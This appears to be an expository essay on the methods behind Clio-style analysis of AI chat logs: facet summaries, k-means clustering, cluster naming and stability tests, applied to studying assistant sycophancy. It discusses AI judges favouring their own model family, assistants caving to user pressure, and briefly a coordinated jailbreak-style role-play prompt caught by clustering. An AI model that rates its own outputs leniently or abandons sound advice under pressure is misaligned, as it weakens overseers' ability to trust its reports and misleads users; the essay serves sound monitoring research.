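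The effect extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers that the judging model had not written itself. Some families may win more often because they write better answers, so the study compared how different judges rated the same answers. Qwen's answers, for example, received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families received more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this gain seems to come from familiarity. Judges found their own family's text about twice as predictable, word by word, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%.

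Clio's prompt states that the transcript is between a user and Claude, but deleting the name might do little to reduce bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial (2026)*, a study of medical answers, hiding which model had written an answer removed only about 8% of the bias. The most relevant result for safety research comes from *CAREBench (2026)*, a test of how models respond when children may be at risk. Judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from their own family.

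Anthropic describes a tendency in Claude to name minor issues. This leniency would push in the opposite direction, but the two may not cancel out. Leniency may also bias comparisons between subjects, because Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on some medical topics, such as communication and emergency referrals, than on accuracy. A difference in sycophancy between relationship advice and legal advice could partly reflect differences in the model's leniency.

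*CoEval (2026)*, a method for ranking models, avoids the problem by never using a model to score answers from its own vendor's models. To do the same with private logs, a company would have to send them to a competitor, unless it ran another developer's open model on its own machines. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias without removing it.

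Public conversations allow an easier check. A researcher can have Claude and an outside model label the same set of conversations, some with Claude and some with another assistant. Suppose Claude labels the assistant as giving in to the user in 8% of the Claude conversations and 12% of the others, while the outside model's rates are 11% and 12%. The rates match for the other assistant but Claude's is three percentage points lower for its own conversations, which is what leniency towards itself would produce.

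### Naming the theme but not the answers

Researchers studying behaviour usually have to choose a theme for the summary. A general summary will mostly cover the conversation's subject, because that is what most of the conversation is about. A summary focused on a theme keeps the relevant detail, but the more the question reveals about the expected answer, the more the model's answers will repeat it.

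In *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) wanted software to sort the mistakes of conversational systems into types, including types it had never seen. They first had a model summarise each dialogue in at most 250 characters, giving extra weight to any error in the system's last message, but they didn't give it the definitions of the known error types. They feared that including the definitions would lead the sorting software to rely on telltale phrases for those types and make it worse at recognising new ones.

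The same reasoning applies to a facet about deference. Definitions of capitulation, flattery and false balance belong in a classifier. If the facet prompt includes them, the summaries will tend to use those words, and the clusters will reproduce the researcher's own list while appearing to be a discovery.

There is modest evidence that the summaries helped. Petrak and colleagues removed the parts of their system one after another, leaving the summaries until last. Removing the summaries lowered accuracy on unknown error types from 19% to 16%. Most of the system was already gone by then, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the summaries add to the complete version.

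They also compared three summarisers. Phi-4-mini mostly wrote short, general summaries that often missed the error, and the software sorted errors less accurately with them in most tests. A small DeepSeek model usually described the error clearly and gave the best results in most tests, but it also added details that were not in the dialogue, such as the user's distress at the mistake. So summaries that sort conversations well can still contain invented feelings, which would mislead a researcher studying how users felt.

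Every dialogue in the experiments ended in an error, so an instruction to focus on errors could do little harm. In real logs, where most replies are fine, the same instruction would need to let the model answer that there was no error.

### Rewriting a bad facet

A researcher interested in deference might begin with this question: "How did the assistant cave in to pressure from the user?" It assumes that the assistant gave in and that the user applied pressure, and it offers no way to say otherwise. A better version would be:

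"If the user disagreed with something the assistant said, what reason did the user give, and what did the assistant do next? Describe events in the order they happened. Write 'the user said' for anything that only the user claimed. If the user did not disagree, answer 'no disagreement'."

The table shows the kind of answer each version might produce for three invented conversations.

| Conversation | First version | Rewritten version |
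|---|---|---|
| The tenant mentions her friend | The assistant abandoned its advice under pressure. | The user said a friend had done it without trouble, and the assistant withdrew its advice. |
| Another tenant quotes a clause that allows it | The assistant abandoned its advice under pressure. | The user said the lease allowed it and quoted a clause, and the assistant corrected itself. |
| A user asks for a lasagne recipe and says thanks | The assistant complied with the user's demand for a recipe. | No disagreement |

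The first version of the question produces identical summaries for the two tenants, so their conversations would end up in the same cluster even though the assistant was right to change its answer for one of them. The rewritten version keeps the reason for each objection, so the researcher can decide later which reasons are good. The researcher would also have to delete the instruction in Clio's prompt against mentioning the assistant, and let the model write the opening words of its answer.

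## Grouping the summaries and choosing how many clusters

Once the model has answered the question about disagreement for every conversation, the researcher has 100,000 short texts to sort. A clustering algorithm groups them by their embeddings. With the most common algorithm, the researcher has to choose the number of groups beforehand.

### Turning summaries into points

Clio computed its embeddings with all-mpnet-base-v2, a small public model that turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers. The model's developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of related texts so that related texts would get similar lists. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, but with 768 dimensions instead of two. The distance between two points indicates how similar the two texts are, though no single number has a readable meaning.

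That resemblance may not be the kind a safety researcher needs. An embedding model could easily place "The assistant withdrew its advice after the user mentioned a friend" close to "The assistant repeated its advice after the user mentioned a friend", which differs by one verb but describes the opposite behaviour. A researcher can test for this by writing a few dozen such pairs and checking whether summaries of the same behaviour lie closer together than summaries of opposite behaviour.

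### How k-means works

Clio groups the points with k-means, where k is the number of clusters. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose k starting centres, for example by picking k summaries at random.
2. Assign every summary to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the summaries assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no summary changes cluster.

The aim is to make one total, J, as small as possible:

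J = the sum, over all summaries, of (distance from the summary to the centre of its cluster)²

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, so the algorithm always stops. It may stop at a division that is not the best, so software usually tries several random starts and keeps the result with the lowest J.

Suppose each summary had only one coordinate, and six summaries lay at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. With one cluster, the centre is 5 and J is 16 + 9 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 58. With two clusters, suppose the centres start at 1 and 2. The summary at 1 goes to the first centre and the other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 5.8. The summaries at 2 and 3 are now closer to the first centre, so they switch. The centres move to 2 and 8, and nothing changes after that. Each cluster adds 1 + 0 + 1, so J is 4, 93% lower than with one cluster.

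Now suppose that the six summaries are evenly spaced at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. One cluster gives a J of 17.5. Two clusters, 1 to 3 and 4 to 6, give a J of 4, which is 77% lower. The algorithm has produced two clusters and a much lower J even though the data contain no groups.

| Number of clusters | Lowest J for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | Lowest J for 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
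| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible J falls with every added cluster until it reaches zero. If one summary in the best division into k clusters does not lie exactly at its cluster's centre, moving it into a cluster of its own lowers J, because it now adds nothing and the cluster it left becomes tighter. The best division into k + 1 clusters must be at least as good as this one. Choosing k by minimising J would therefore produce one cluster per conversation.

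A common remedy is to plot J against k and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters help much less. In both columns of the table, however, the elbow is at two clusters.

In practice, people choose the number of clusters largely for convenience. Tamkin and colleagues adjust it to the size of the dataset and sometimes use many thousands. They don't publish the exact values, because people coordinating abuse could use them to work out how much they could do without their activity forming a separate cluster. Their cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. The Stanford group in Anthropic's 2026 trial received much coarser results. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 185 clusters of user requests from 249,834 conversations, or about 1,350 per cluster, which doesn't mean that people make 185 kinds of request.

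### Splitting one behaviour and lumping several together

The same run can over-cluster some summaries and under-cluster others. Suppose 1,000 summaries are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and ten more lie together at 20. Most people would see one wide group and one tiny group. If k-means with two clusters divided them that way, J would be about 8,300, all of it from the wide group. Cutting the wide group in half and adding the ten distant summaries to the nearer half gives a J of about 3,600. The division with the lower J therefore splits a group that has no internal boundary and merges the only separate group into another cluster.

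With three clusters, the ten summaries get their own cluster, but the wide group is still split in half. A larger k therefore makes rare behaviour easier to find but splits common behaviour into more pieces. This matters for safety research, where the rare group may be the important one.

Anthropic warns that variation in how Claude describes a behaviour can also spread one topic over several clusters. If Claude writes in some summaries that the assistant "withdrew its advice", and in others that it "deferred to the user" or "revised its position", 3,000 similar conversations might become three clusters of 1,000. A researcher who ranked problems by cluster size would then place this one too low. Splitting can also distort comparisons between languages. Tamkin and colleagues looked for clusters in which Spanish, Chinese or Japanese was unusually common, and they caution that other clusters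 may cover the same behaviour with a different mix of languages.

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) may have used too many clusters in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They simulated conversations between people in a mental health crisis and four language models, then clustered the 51,693 replies that a classifier had flagged as harmful. They report fifteen distinct failure patterns, but three of the clusters have the same label, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", and together contain about 40% of the harmful replies.

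The three clusters do differ. One is mostly about suicide and depression, and another is mostly about psychosis, with models treating users' experiences as coincidences. The third is more about addiction, and most of its replies came from GPT-5. Each embedding combined the user's message with the reply, so the subject of the crisis probably helped to separate the clusters. The division may be useful to someone designing a response to psychosis, but it may also have led to one type of model failure being counted as three. Alternatively, the behaviours may really differ, and the labelling model, which saw only 10 to 15 examples per cluster, may have missed the difference.

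Lumping is harder to notice, because the separate behaviours never appear in the results. Anthropic says a single cluster can combine several distinct behaviours when the topics are small. Its privacy rules make this more likely, because the system merges some clusters below the minimum size for release. Suppose the minimum were 200 conversations, and the assistant dropped a correct warning about medication in 120 conversations and a correct bug report in 110. The researcher might receive one cluster of 230 about abandoned technical advice, and could not tell that about half of it concerned medicine.

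Tamkin and colleagues found an example of lumping when they tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. The system put many questions about geopolitics into a broad category called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". They judged the category technically correct but not coherent.

### What a continuous range means for "types"

Tamkin and colleagues describe their data as "fundamentally a continuous manifold of conversation types", without discrete, well-separated clusters. They use "manifold" to mean, roughly, a connected surface on which small steps lead from any kind of conversation to any other. Between the tenant who mentions a friend and the tenant who quotes her lease, there are users who half remember an article, cite a website, or quote the lease but misread it. No sharp line along this range separates giving in from accepting a good argument.

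When there are no clear gaps between the summaries, k-means divides them much as a planner divides a city into districts. The clusters are useful for finding one's way around the data and may differ a good deal from one another, but the researcher chooses how many there are. A cluster can show that conversations like those near its centre exist. Calling it a type also suggests that its members share something that the conversations just across the border lack. A claim such as "assistants give in to users in four ways" therefore needs evidence from outside the clustering.

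Comparisons between clusters may also depend on where the borders fall. Shao and colleagues rated how much was at stake in each conversation from 0 to 3 and averaged the ratings within nine broad groups of requests. Legal and financial guidance averaged 2.14 and academic coursework 1.06, a gap that redrawing the borders would be unlikely to close. But business averaged 1.75 and career support 1.70, and moving some conversations about freelance contracts from one group to the other might reverse their order.

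Some clusters do stand apart from the rest. Clio once found a large set of conversations from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Identical prompts should produce nearly identical summaries, and these would form a tight clump with little around it. But the evidence that the accounts were acting together came from investigating them, not from the shape of the cluster.

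### Silhouette scores and structureless data

The silhouette score is a common measure of how well separated clusters are. For each summary, a is its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means the summary lies well inside its cluster, 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another cluster. Researchers average the scores across all summaries and often choose the number of clusters, k, that gives the highest average.

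For the summary at 3 in the grouped example, a is 1.5 and b is 5, so its score is 0.70. In the evenly spaced example, a is still 1.5 for the summary at 3 but b is 2, so its score is 0.25. The average score over all six summaries is 0.77 in the grouped example and 0.51 in the evenly spaced one, so data with no groups can have a clearly positive score.

Scores for real text tend to be lower. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues clustered the 2,160 scenarios behind their conversations, the best score was 0.273, for two clusters. *JE-IRT* (2025), a study of language model abilities, divided exam questions into between 37 and 87 clusters and found low scores throughout. A study of customer-support chats, *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026), reports 0.28 for k-means but an average of 0.72 for a pipeline that first compressed the embeddings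 with UMAP. The compression may explain some of that gap, because UMAP tends to pull neighbouring points into tighter clumps. Researchers should therefore calculate the score on the original embeddings too.

The silhouette score also cannot show that the data should stay in one cluster, because it can only be calculated for two or more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues first divided the harmful replies into four broad categories, then used the score to choose how many clusters, from two to ten, to split each category into. They split three of the four into two clusters, the fewest allowed. Two of the clusters with the same label together make up one of these three categories.

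Comparing the real data with artificial data that have no groups helps with this problem. The researcher clusters both in the same way and checks whether the real data divide more cleanly. In the one-dimensional example, J falls by 77% even for evenly spaced points, so only the difference between 77% and 93% could count as evidence of groups. *The elbow statistic* (2026) develops this comparison into a test. It generates many structureless datasets of the same size as the real one, measures how sharply J bends at each k, and checks whether the bend in the real data is unusually sharp. An earlier test, in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016), divides the real data into two clusters and compares the result with the same division of data whose distribution has a single peak.

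The choice of comparison data can decide whether the summaries look clustered. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) warns that, in two or more dimensions, some tests are very sensitive to the shape of the region the artificial points are drawn from. The problem is worse for embeddings because real summaries occupy a small, irregular part of a 768-dimensional space. Almost any real data would look clustered beside artificial points that filled a whole box evenly. A single bell-shaped cloud with the same averages and correlations as the real embeddings would be a better comparison, though real data lying on a curved surface without gaps might still look clustered beside it.

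*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) explains that the test has found no evidence of real clusters if the real data divide no more cleanly than the artificial data. It adds that if the real data do divide more cleanly, the result is only as convincing as the argument that the artificial data reproduce everything about the real data except the clusters.

### How much clusters change from run to run

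Anthropic tells researchers that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, but doesn't say how different. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of summaries both runs either group together or keep apart.

Suppose five summaries lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Cutting after 2 and cutting after 3 both give a J of 2.5, and k-means can stop at either, depending on where it starts. The five summaries form ten pairs, and the two divisions agree on six of them. Random divisions with the same group sizes would agree on 5.2 pairs on average. The index is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, or (6 − 5.2) / (10 − 5.2), which is 0.17. Identical divisions score 1, and random ones average 0. If the summaries lie at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, k-means reaches the same two clusters whichever two summaries it starts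 from, so the index is always 1.

Rerunning k-means with a new random seed tests only whether the clusters depend on the starting centres. Rerunning the summariser also tests whether they depend on chance differences in the wording of the summaries. Rewording the facet question tests whether they depend on its phrasing. For example, a cluster of assistants giving in might appear when the question is "what did the assistant do next?" but disappear when it is "how did the assistant respond to the objection?"

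The published figures on agreement between clustering runs come from text other than conversations. *AgentGrad* (2026) ran a language model five times to group suggestions for improving a set of prompts. The agreement index between runs was 0.515 on one benchmark and 0.412 on another, so the groupings were far from both random and identical. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on the embeddings of GPT-2's vocabulary and found that agreement fell as the number of clusters rose, although it stayed well above chance. If the same holds for conversations, systems with thousands of clusters will have the least repeatable groupings.

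Some reports of stability are based on comparing each run with categories made by people. *RAILS* (2026), a method for sorting texts in batches, reports that its scores on this comparison varied little when the texts arrived in a different order, and *JE-IRT* found similarly little variation over ten random seeds. However, two runs can match those categories equally well while grouping the texts differently.

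High agreement between runs doesn't prove that the clusters are separate. In *Clustering without clusters*, von Wegner and Hermann (2026) tested this on four mathematical systems whose states form one connected shape, so the right number of clusters was one. They ran k-means on 50 simulations of each system and chose the number of clusters with a combination of seven criteria, including the silhouette score. This gave roughly four to eight clusters for every system, with centres in nearly the same places each time. The procedure could not return fewer than four, so the lower end of that range means little, but it still produced nearly the same clusters each time in data that had no separate groups. Two of the systems model neurons or brain activity, and the other two are general examples of chaotic motion. None of them is text, but k-means works the same way on any set of points.

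*Truecluster*, a paper on choosing clustering models, gives a simpler case. When points are scattered evenly over a square, repeated clusterings show misleadingly high agreement for four clusters, because the square's shape favours the same division each time. Low agreement is therefore more informative than high agreement, since it shows that the borders between clusters are arbitrary.

An average over the whole dataset can hide large differences between clusters, so the researcher should also follow each important cluster from run to run. The tenant's cluster is fairly robust if 550 of its 601 conversations end up together again, but not if they scatter over nine clusters. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) used a related check on research abstracts. A language model independently sorted the abstracts into the same categories, and the study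 kept a cluster only if the model put at least 60% of its members back in it, so up to 40% of a kept cluster's members could still be in dispute.

Researchers sometimes use stability to choose their settings. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) searched for settings that gave similar clusters across random seeds, among other aims. Stability on the same data is then no longer independent evidence. Holding back half of the conversations gives better evidence. Researchers cluster the first half and assign each conversation in the second half to the nearest centre. They then cluster the second half from scratch and compare its two groupings with the adjusted Rand index.

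A held-out sample reveals clusters that depend on which conversations happened to be sampled, but not errors that the summariser makes in both halves. In a sample of 100,000, even arbitrary cluster boundaries may fall in similar places in both halves. For most exploratory work, it is more useful to run the analysis with, say, 100, 200 and 400 clusters, report only the patterns that appear at every setting, and treat those that appear only with the largest number of clusters as leads to check.

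### Density-based clustering

HDBSCAN, the best-known alternative to k-means, looks for regions where points are crowded together. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), which applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, describes the procedure. The software varies how crowded a region must be to count as a cluster, keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of these thresholds, and marks the remaining points as noise. Researchers don't have to choose k, but they do have to choose settings such as the minimum cluster size.

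The method can find only one group in the data, as it did for all four of von Wegner and Hermann's systems. On text, this can leave the researcher with few clusters to work with. *LLMs Enable Bag-of-Texts Representations for Short-Text Clustering* (2025) tested HDBSCAN on collections that people had already sorted. HDBSCAN found only two clusters in a set of banking questions with 77 categories when it used embeddings from the language model BERT, but it found 73 after a language model had helped refine the embeddings. The original embeddings apparently had no clear gaps between categories that people could distinguish. K-means and HDBSCAN performed almost equally well on average across all the collections.

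Tamkin and colleagues tried HDBSCAN for arranging clusters into a hierarchy and judged the results worse than Claude's, but gave no figures. They chose k-means for the basic clusters after trying other algorithms. K-means suits a browsable overview of everything people do because it assigns every conversation to a cluster. HDBSCAN suits a search for coordinated accounts, whose conversations may form a dense clump. The conversations it leaves unclustered as noise also deserve attention, because unusual misuse may be among them. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* left 4.9% of its texts as outliers, and the same share of 100,000 conversations would be 4,900.

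### Categories written by a language model

Other methods use a language model to write the categories. LLooM, a concept induction method, uses a model to condense the texts, groups the results, and has the model propose a concept for each group. It then scores every text against every concept, so one conversation can match several.

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) used LLooM on 1,309 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give to AI assistants. They first coded 41 prompts by hand and organised the results under three broad questions, which they gave to LLooM as starting points. It returned 240 concepts, which the researchers grouped into seven topics themselves, so LLooM widened the search but did not determine the number of topics. Because the starting points came from the hand coding, any similarity between the hand-coded topics and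 the final seven is weak evidence that either set is right.

TnT-LLM forms categories by having a model read the summaries in batches, rather than by using distances between embeddings. The model drafts a list of categories from the first batch and revises it with each further batch. A model then sorts the texts into the finished list. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) applied the method twice to 182,330 WildChat conversations, producing 28 topics and 455 subtopics. On samples of 100 conversations, people agreed with the model about as well as they agreed with each other, both with kappas of about 0.6. The model could therefore apply the list about as consistently as a person, but the test did not measure whether a different list would have been better.

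TopicGPT also builds a list of topics, adding one when a text fits none of those already there and later merging near-duplicates. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) rebuilt TopicGPT and several other methods with newer models, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write categories and GPT-5-mini to sort texts. It also tested k-means on embeddings from a language model, and found that a method can be given the right number of clusters and still group texts poorly. The three reported scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on a collection with 77 categories, but only from 0.04 to 0.17 on one with 27.

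*RAILS* combines the two approaches. It uses embeddings to find existing labels that might fit a text, and a language model then picks one or creates a new label. Changing the language model affected the results far more than changing the embedding model did. Researchers who use such a method should therefore repeat the analysis with a language model from another developer.

People can read and dispute the definition of a written category, which they can't do with a cluster border in 768 dimensions. But the model may write categories that reflect its existing biases rather than the data, and the first batches can influence how it categorises later ones. It may also miss rare behaviour. If it drafts its list from 5,000 summaries, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will probably not appear among them. k-means processes every summary, though it may still absorb the rare ones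 into a larger cluster.

For monitoring over several months, stable categories matter more than the best division each time, because counts can't be compared from month to month if the clusters keep changing. The customer-support system assigned new chats to its existing clusters for 90 days and had a language model revise the clusters only when their quality scores fell too far. A new kind of misuse could therefore go unnoticed in an old cluster until it grew large enough to affect the scores.

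## Naming the clusters and arranging them in a hierarchy

K-means groups the summaries but doesn't name the groups, so a model writes a name and a short description for each. Researchers who cannot open the conversations see only the name, the description and the size of each group.

### How Clio names a cluster

To name a cluster, Tamkin and colleagues give Claude a random sample of 50 summaries from it, along with the 50 summaries from other clusters that lie closest to its centre. Claude writes a two-sentence description that fits the members and sets them apart from these neighbours, then a name of at most ten words. The name should reflect most of the members and be specific, so "Assist with high school math homework" is better than "Help with homework". Researchers can add requirements for each facet. For example, names for the facet about requests must be imperatives, such as "Brainstorm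 ideas for a birthday party".

A cluster with a harmless-sounding name can still contain a few harmful conversations. A sample of 50 covers about 8% of the tenant's cluster of 601. If six of the 601 conversations involved dangerous medical advice, there would be a 59% chance that the sample included none of them. Even if it included one, the instruction that the name should reflect most of the members would tend to keep the medical advice out of the name.

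A cluster's name also depends on the nearest summaries outside it. The name of the tenant's cluster will probably stress giving in if those summaries describe assistants that kept to their advice, and contracts or housing if they describe assistants that gave in on medical questions. Changing the number of clusters changes which summaries are nearby, so a cluster can get a new name even if its members stay the same. Names also vary by chance, because Clio's naming model runs at a temperature of 1, compared with 0.2 for the summariser.

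### Building the levels

A large run can produce thousands of clusters, which Clio arranges in a hierarchy. Analysts choose the number of levels (L) and roughly how many categories they want at the top. The software then sets a target for each level in between, so that the number of categories shrinks by the same factor at every step:

(categories at one level) / (categories at the level below) = (number at the top / number at the base)^(1/(L − 1))

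With 1,000 base clusters, ten top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level should have about 100 categories. Claude may return between half and one and a half times the target. Each new level takes five steps:

1. The software embeds the name and description of every cluster and uses k-means to gather the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for one prompt.
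2. Claude reads each neighbourhood, along with the nearest clusters outside it, and proposes broader categories.
3. Claude merges similar proposals from different neighbourhoods.
4. Claude assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. The software shuffles the list of categories so that their order doesn't favour any of them.
5. Claude writes a new name and description for each category, based on the clusters it now contains.

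These steps use only the clusters' names and descriptions, not the conversations or their summaries. A cluster with a misleading name can therefore end up in the wrong category, and no later step would correct it.

Tamkin and colleagues use a table to trace three WildChat conversations up the hierarchy. In one, a user asked why their crew in the Roblox game Jailbreak would want to play ranked three-a-side matches while the top crews were online.

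| Level | Question about a game | Question about reducing GPU use when fine-tuning a model | Question about what is real in philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life |
| Intermediate | Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions |
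| Top | Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |

The base name suits the Jailbreak question. The name at the next level mentions sports business, which the user didn't ask about. Claude probably put a cluster about sports business in the same category and wrote a name to cover both. The top name doesn't mention games. The other two conversations have almost nothing in common, yet they share a top category whose name would fit most of what people ask an assistant.

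Names don't always get broader at higher levels of the hierarchy. For a conversation about modifying Minecraft, the base and top clusters have the same name ("Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design"), while the name of the cluster between them also covers playing games. A researcher has to look at the clusters inside a top category to find out what it contains.

Claude must also choose one parent for each cluster, even when several would fit. The tenant's cluster could go under legal advice or under assistants that change their answers. All 601 conversations in the cluster move together, so one doubtful choice can noticeably change the size of both categories.

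### Names that assume the worst

According to Anthropic, Clio's cluster names and descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems. Clio may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". Each label adds a judgement to a description. Agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the assistant had reason to disagree, and neither the cluster's name nor the number of conversations in it shows whether it did.

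Anthropic attributes the exaggeration to the prompts and to Claude's own behaviour. Like the summariser's prompt, the prompts for naming clusters and building the hierarchy include an instruction not to hesitate over harmful topics. In the version that Tamkin and colleagues published, two of them, the prompts for proposing broader categories and for merging similar ones, also include the statement that clusters which clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". The prompt for naming the base clusters doesn't include this phrase.

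The preference therefore mainly affects which broader categories exist. For example, a neighbourhood might contain three clusters that describe assistants giving in to users and several more that describe assistants agreeing with users who were right. Claude might propose "Sycophantic responses to users" as a category and keep it when merging. At the next step, it might assign the clusters of justified agreement to that category too, because no other category fits them better.

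Anthropic says that such instructions help reveal real harms but favour recall over precision. Recall is the share of real problems that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems. Suppose 30 of 500 clusters contain a real problem, and 60 clusters have names that suggest one, including 28 of the 30. Recall is 93% and precision is 47%. An enforcement team that can open the conversations will find nearly all the problems and dismiss 32 false alarms. A researcher who sees only the names may report twice as many problem clusters as there are.

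Claude tends to point out minor issues, so exaggeration can build up in stages. A summary might read "agreed without questioning the user's claim", and a model given 50 such summaries might name the cluster "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic finds that names tend to emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster, although the prompt specifies a name that reflects most of the conversations.

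Topic names seem less affected. Tamkin and colleagues checked names by hand and judged nearly all of them accurate. In clusters of flagged conversations, the most common fault was a name too vague about the harm. But naming a topic, such as tax returns, gives the model less room to pass judgement than naming how the assistant behaved.

An experiment could separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Researchers would have Claude and another developer's model name the same clusters of public conversations, each with and without the prompt's wording about harm. People who had read some of the conversations would then mark the names that overstated what happened. The results in the table are invented.

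| | With the wording about harm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30% overstated | 22% overstated |
| Other model | 18% overstated | 10% overstated |

Here the prompt's wording adds eight percentage points with either model, and using Claude to write the names adds twelve with either prompt. The remaining 10% could come from the summaries, which are the same in all four cases. To test that, the researchers would have to rewrite the summaries with another model too.

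A simpler precaution is to use the requirements Clio allows for each facet, which could ask for names that describe what the assistant did without judging whether it was right. The tenant's cluster might then be called "Assistant changes its answer after the user disagrees", which would also fit the conversations in which users quoted their lease correctly.

### Testing names with intruders and random groups

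Clio's naming prompt doesn't let the model answer that the summaries have nothing in common. As with forced categorisation, the model will produce an answer whether or not there is a good one. Language models are also good at finding phrases that cover almost anything, such as "across diverse fields". The instruction to contrast a cluster with its neighbours adds to the problem, because the model has to describe a difference even where k-means has cut through a continuous range and the summaries on either side may hardly differ.

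A researcher can test whether the model invents themes by having it name groups that have none. The researcher draws 50 summaries at random from the whole dataset and runs the usual naming prompt on them. If the resulting name sounds as precise as the names of the real clusters, then a precise name is not evidence that a cluster is coherent. The researcher can also split one cluster into two random halves and have the model name each half in contrast to the other. Because the split is random, the halves should differ only slightly, by chance, and any larger difference the names describe is the model's invention.

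Intruder tests check coherence more directly. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced them for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They showed people five leading words from a topic plus one word that didn't belong, and asked them to pick out the intruder. It is easy to spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but people can only guess when the topic has no clear meaning. Chang and colleagues found that the models that were best at predicting unseen text, the usual statistical measure, did not necessarily produce the topics that made most sense to people.

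The same test works with summaries. A reader sees five summaries from one cluster and one from another, without the cluster names, and tries to pick the odd one out. A reader who guessed would be right one time in six, or about 5 times in 30, and would get 10 or more out of 30 right only about 2% of the time.

The choice of intruder determines how hard the test is. If intruders came from anywhere in the data, nearly every cluster would pass, because anyone can spot a request for Python code among five conversations about rent. Drawing intruders from the nearest cluster tests whether a reader can tell the two clusters apart.

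Passing this test shows that the summaries belong together, but not that the name is right. To check the name, the researcher needs to mix cluster members that the naming model didn't see with summaries from neighbouring clusters, and ask readers which ones the name fits. If they accept 18 of 20 members and 15 of 20 outsiders, the name describes its own cluster well but hardly distinguishes it from its neighbours. The top category that the philosophy and GPU questions share would probably get a result like this.

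A second model can do the reading at a much larger scale, but it should come from another developer, because a model that shares Claude's tendency to name issues may readily accept "uncritical sycophancy", the name Claude wrote. Readers should also see some original conversations where possible. If the summary of the tenant's conversation already says that the assistant abandoned sound advice, a name that uses the same words will pass any test based only on summaries.

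### The taxonomy of Claude's values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used this procedure in *Values in the Wild* to find out which values Claude expresses. They began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the assistant had to make subjective judgements. They defined a value as a consideration about what is good or desirable that appears to guide a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and listed the assistant's values in one to four words each, or answered "none". This produced 3,307 different values, from "helpfulness" to "filial piety".

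The instructions strongly affected what the model counted as a value. Huang and colleagues give the example of a WildChat conversation in which someone wanted shorter product titles for a shop selling artificial cakes. The model listed the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. With a stricter prompt that counted only the assistant's explicit statements about its beliefs or preferences, the model answered "none".

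The main analysis used the looser instructions for the assistant, but for users it counted only values they had stated. It found values for the assistant in 98.6% of the conversations and for users in 45.1%. Huang and colleagues attribute this gap to the difference in instructions. That difference may also partly explain the finding that Claude's values are concentrated on a few qualities of good service while users' values are more varied, because much of what the looser prompt counts as a value is ordinary competence.

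Huang and colleagues built the taxonomy by embedding the values and applying Clio's method, with Claude 3.5 Haiku refining the proposed categories. They specified four levels, with the individual values at the bottom and five categories at the top. The formula for the two levels in between gives targets of about 380 and 44 categories, but the procedure returned 266 and 26. Huang and colleagues then reviewed every category by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate. The table gives each top category's reported share of all mentions of values.

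| Top category | Share of mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, standards and use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy and self-expression |

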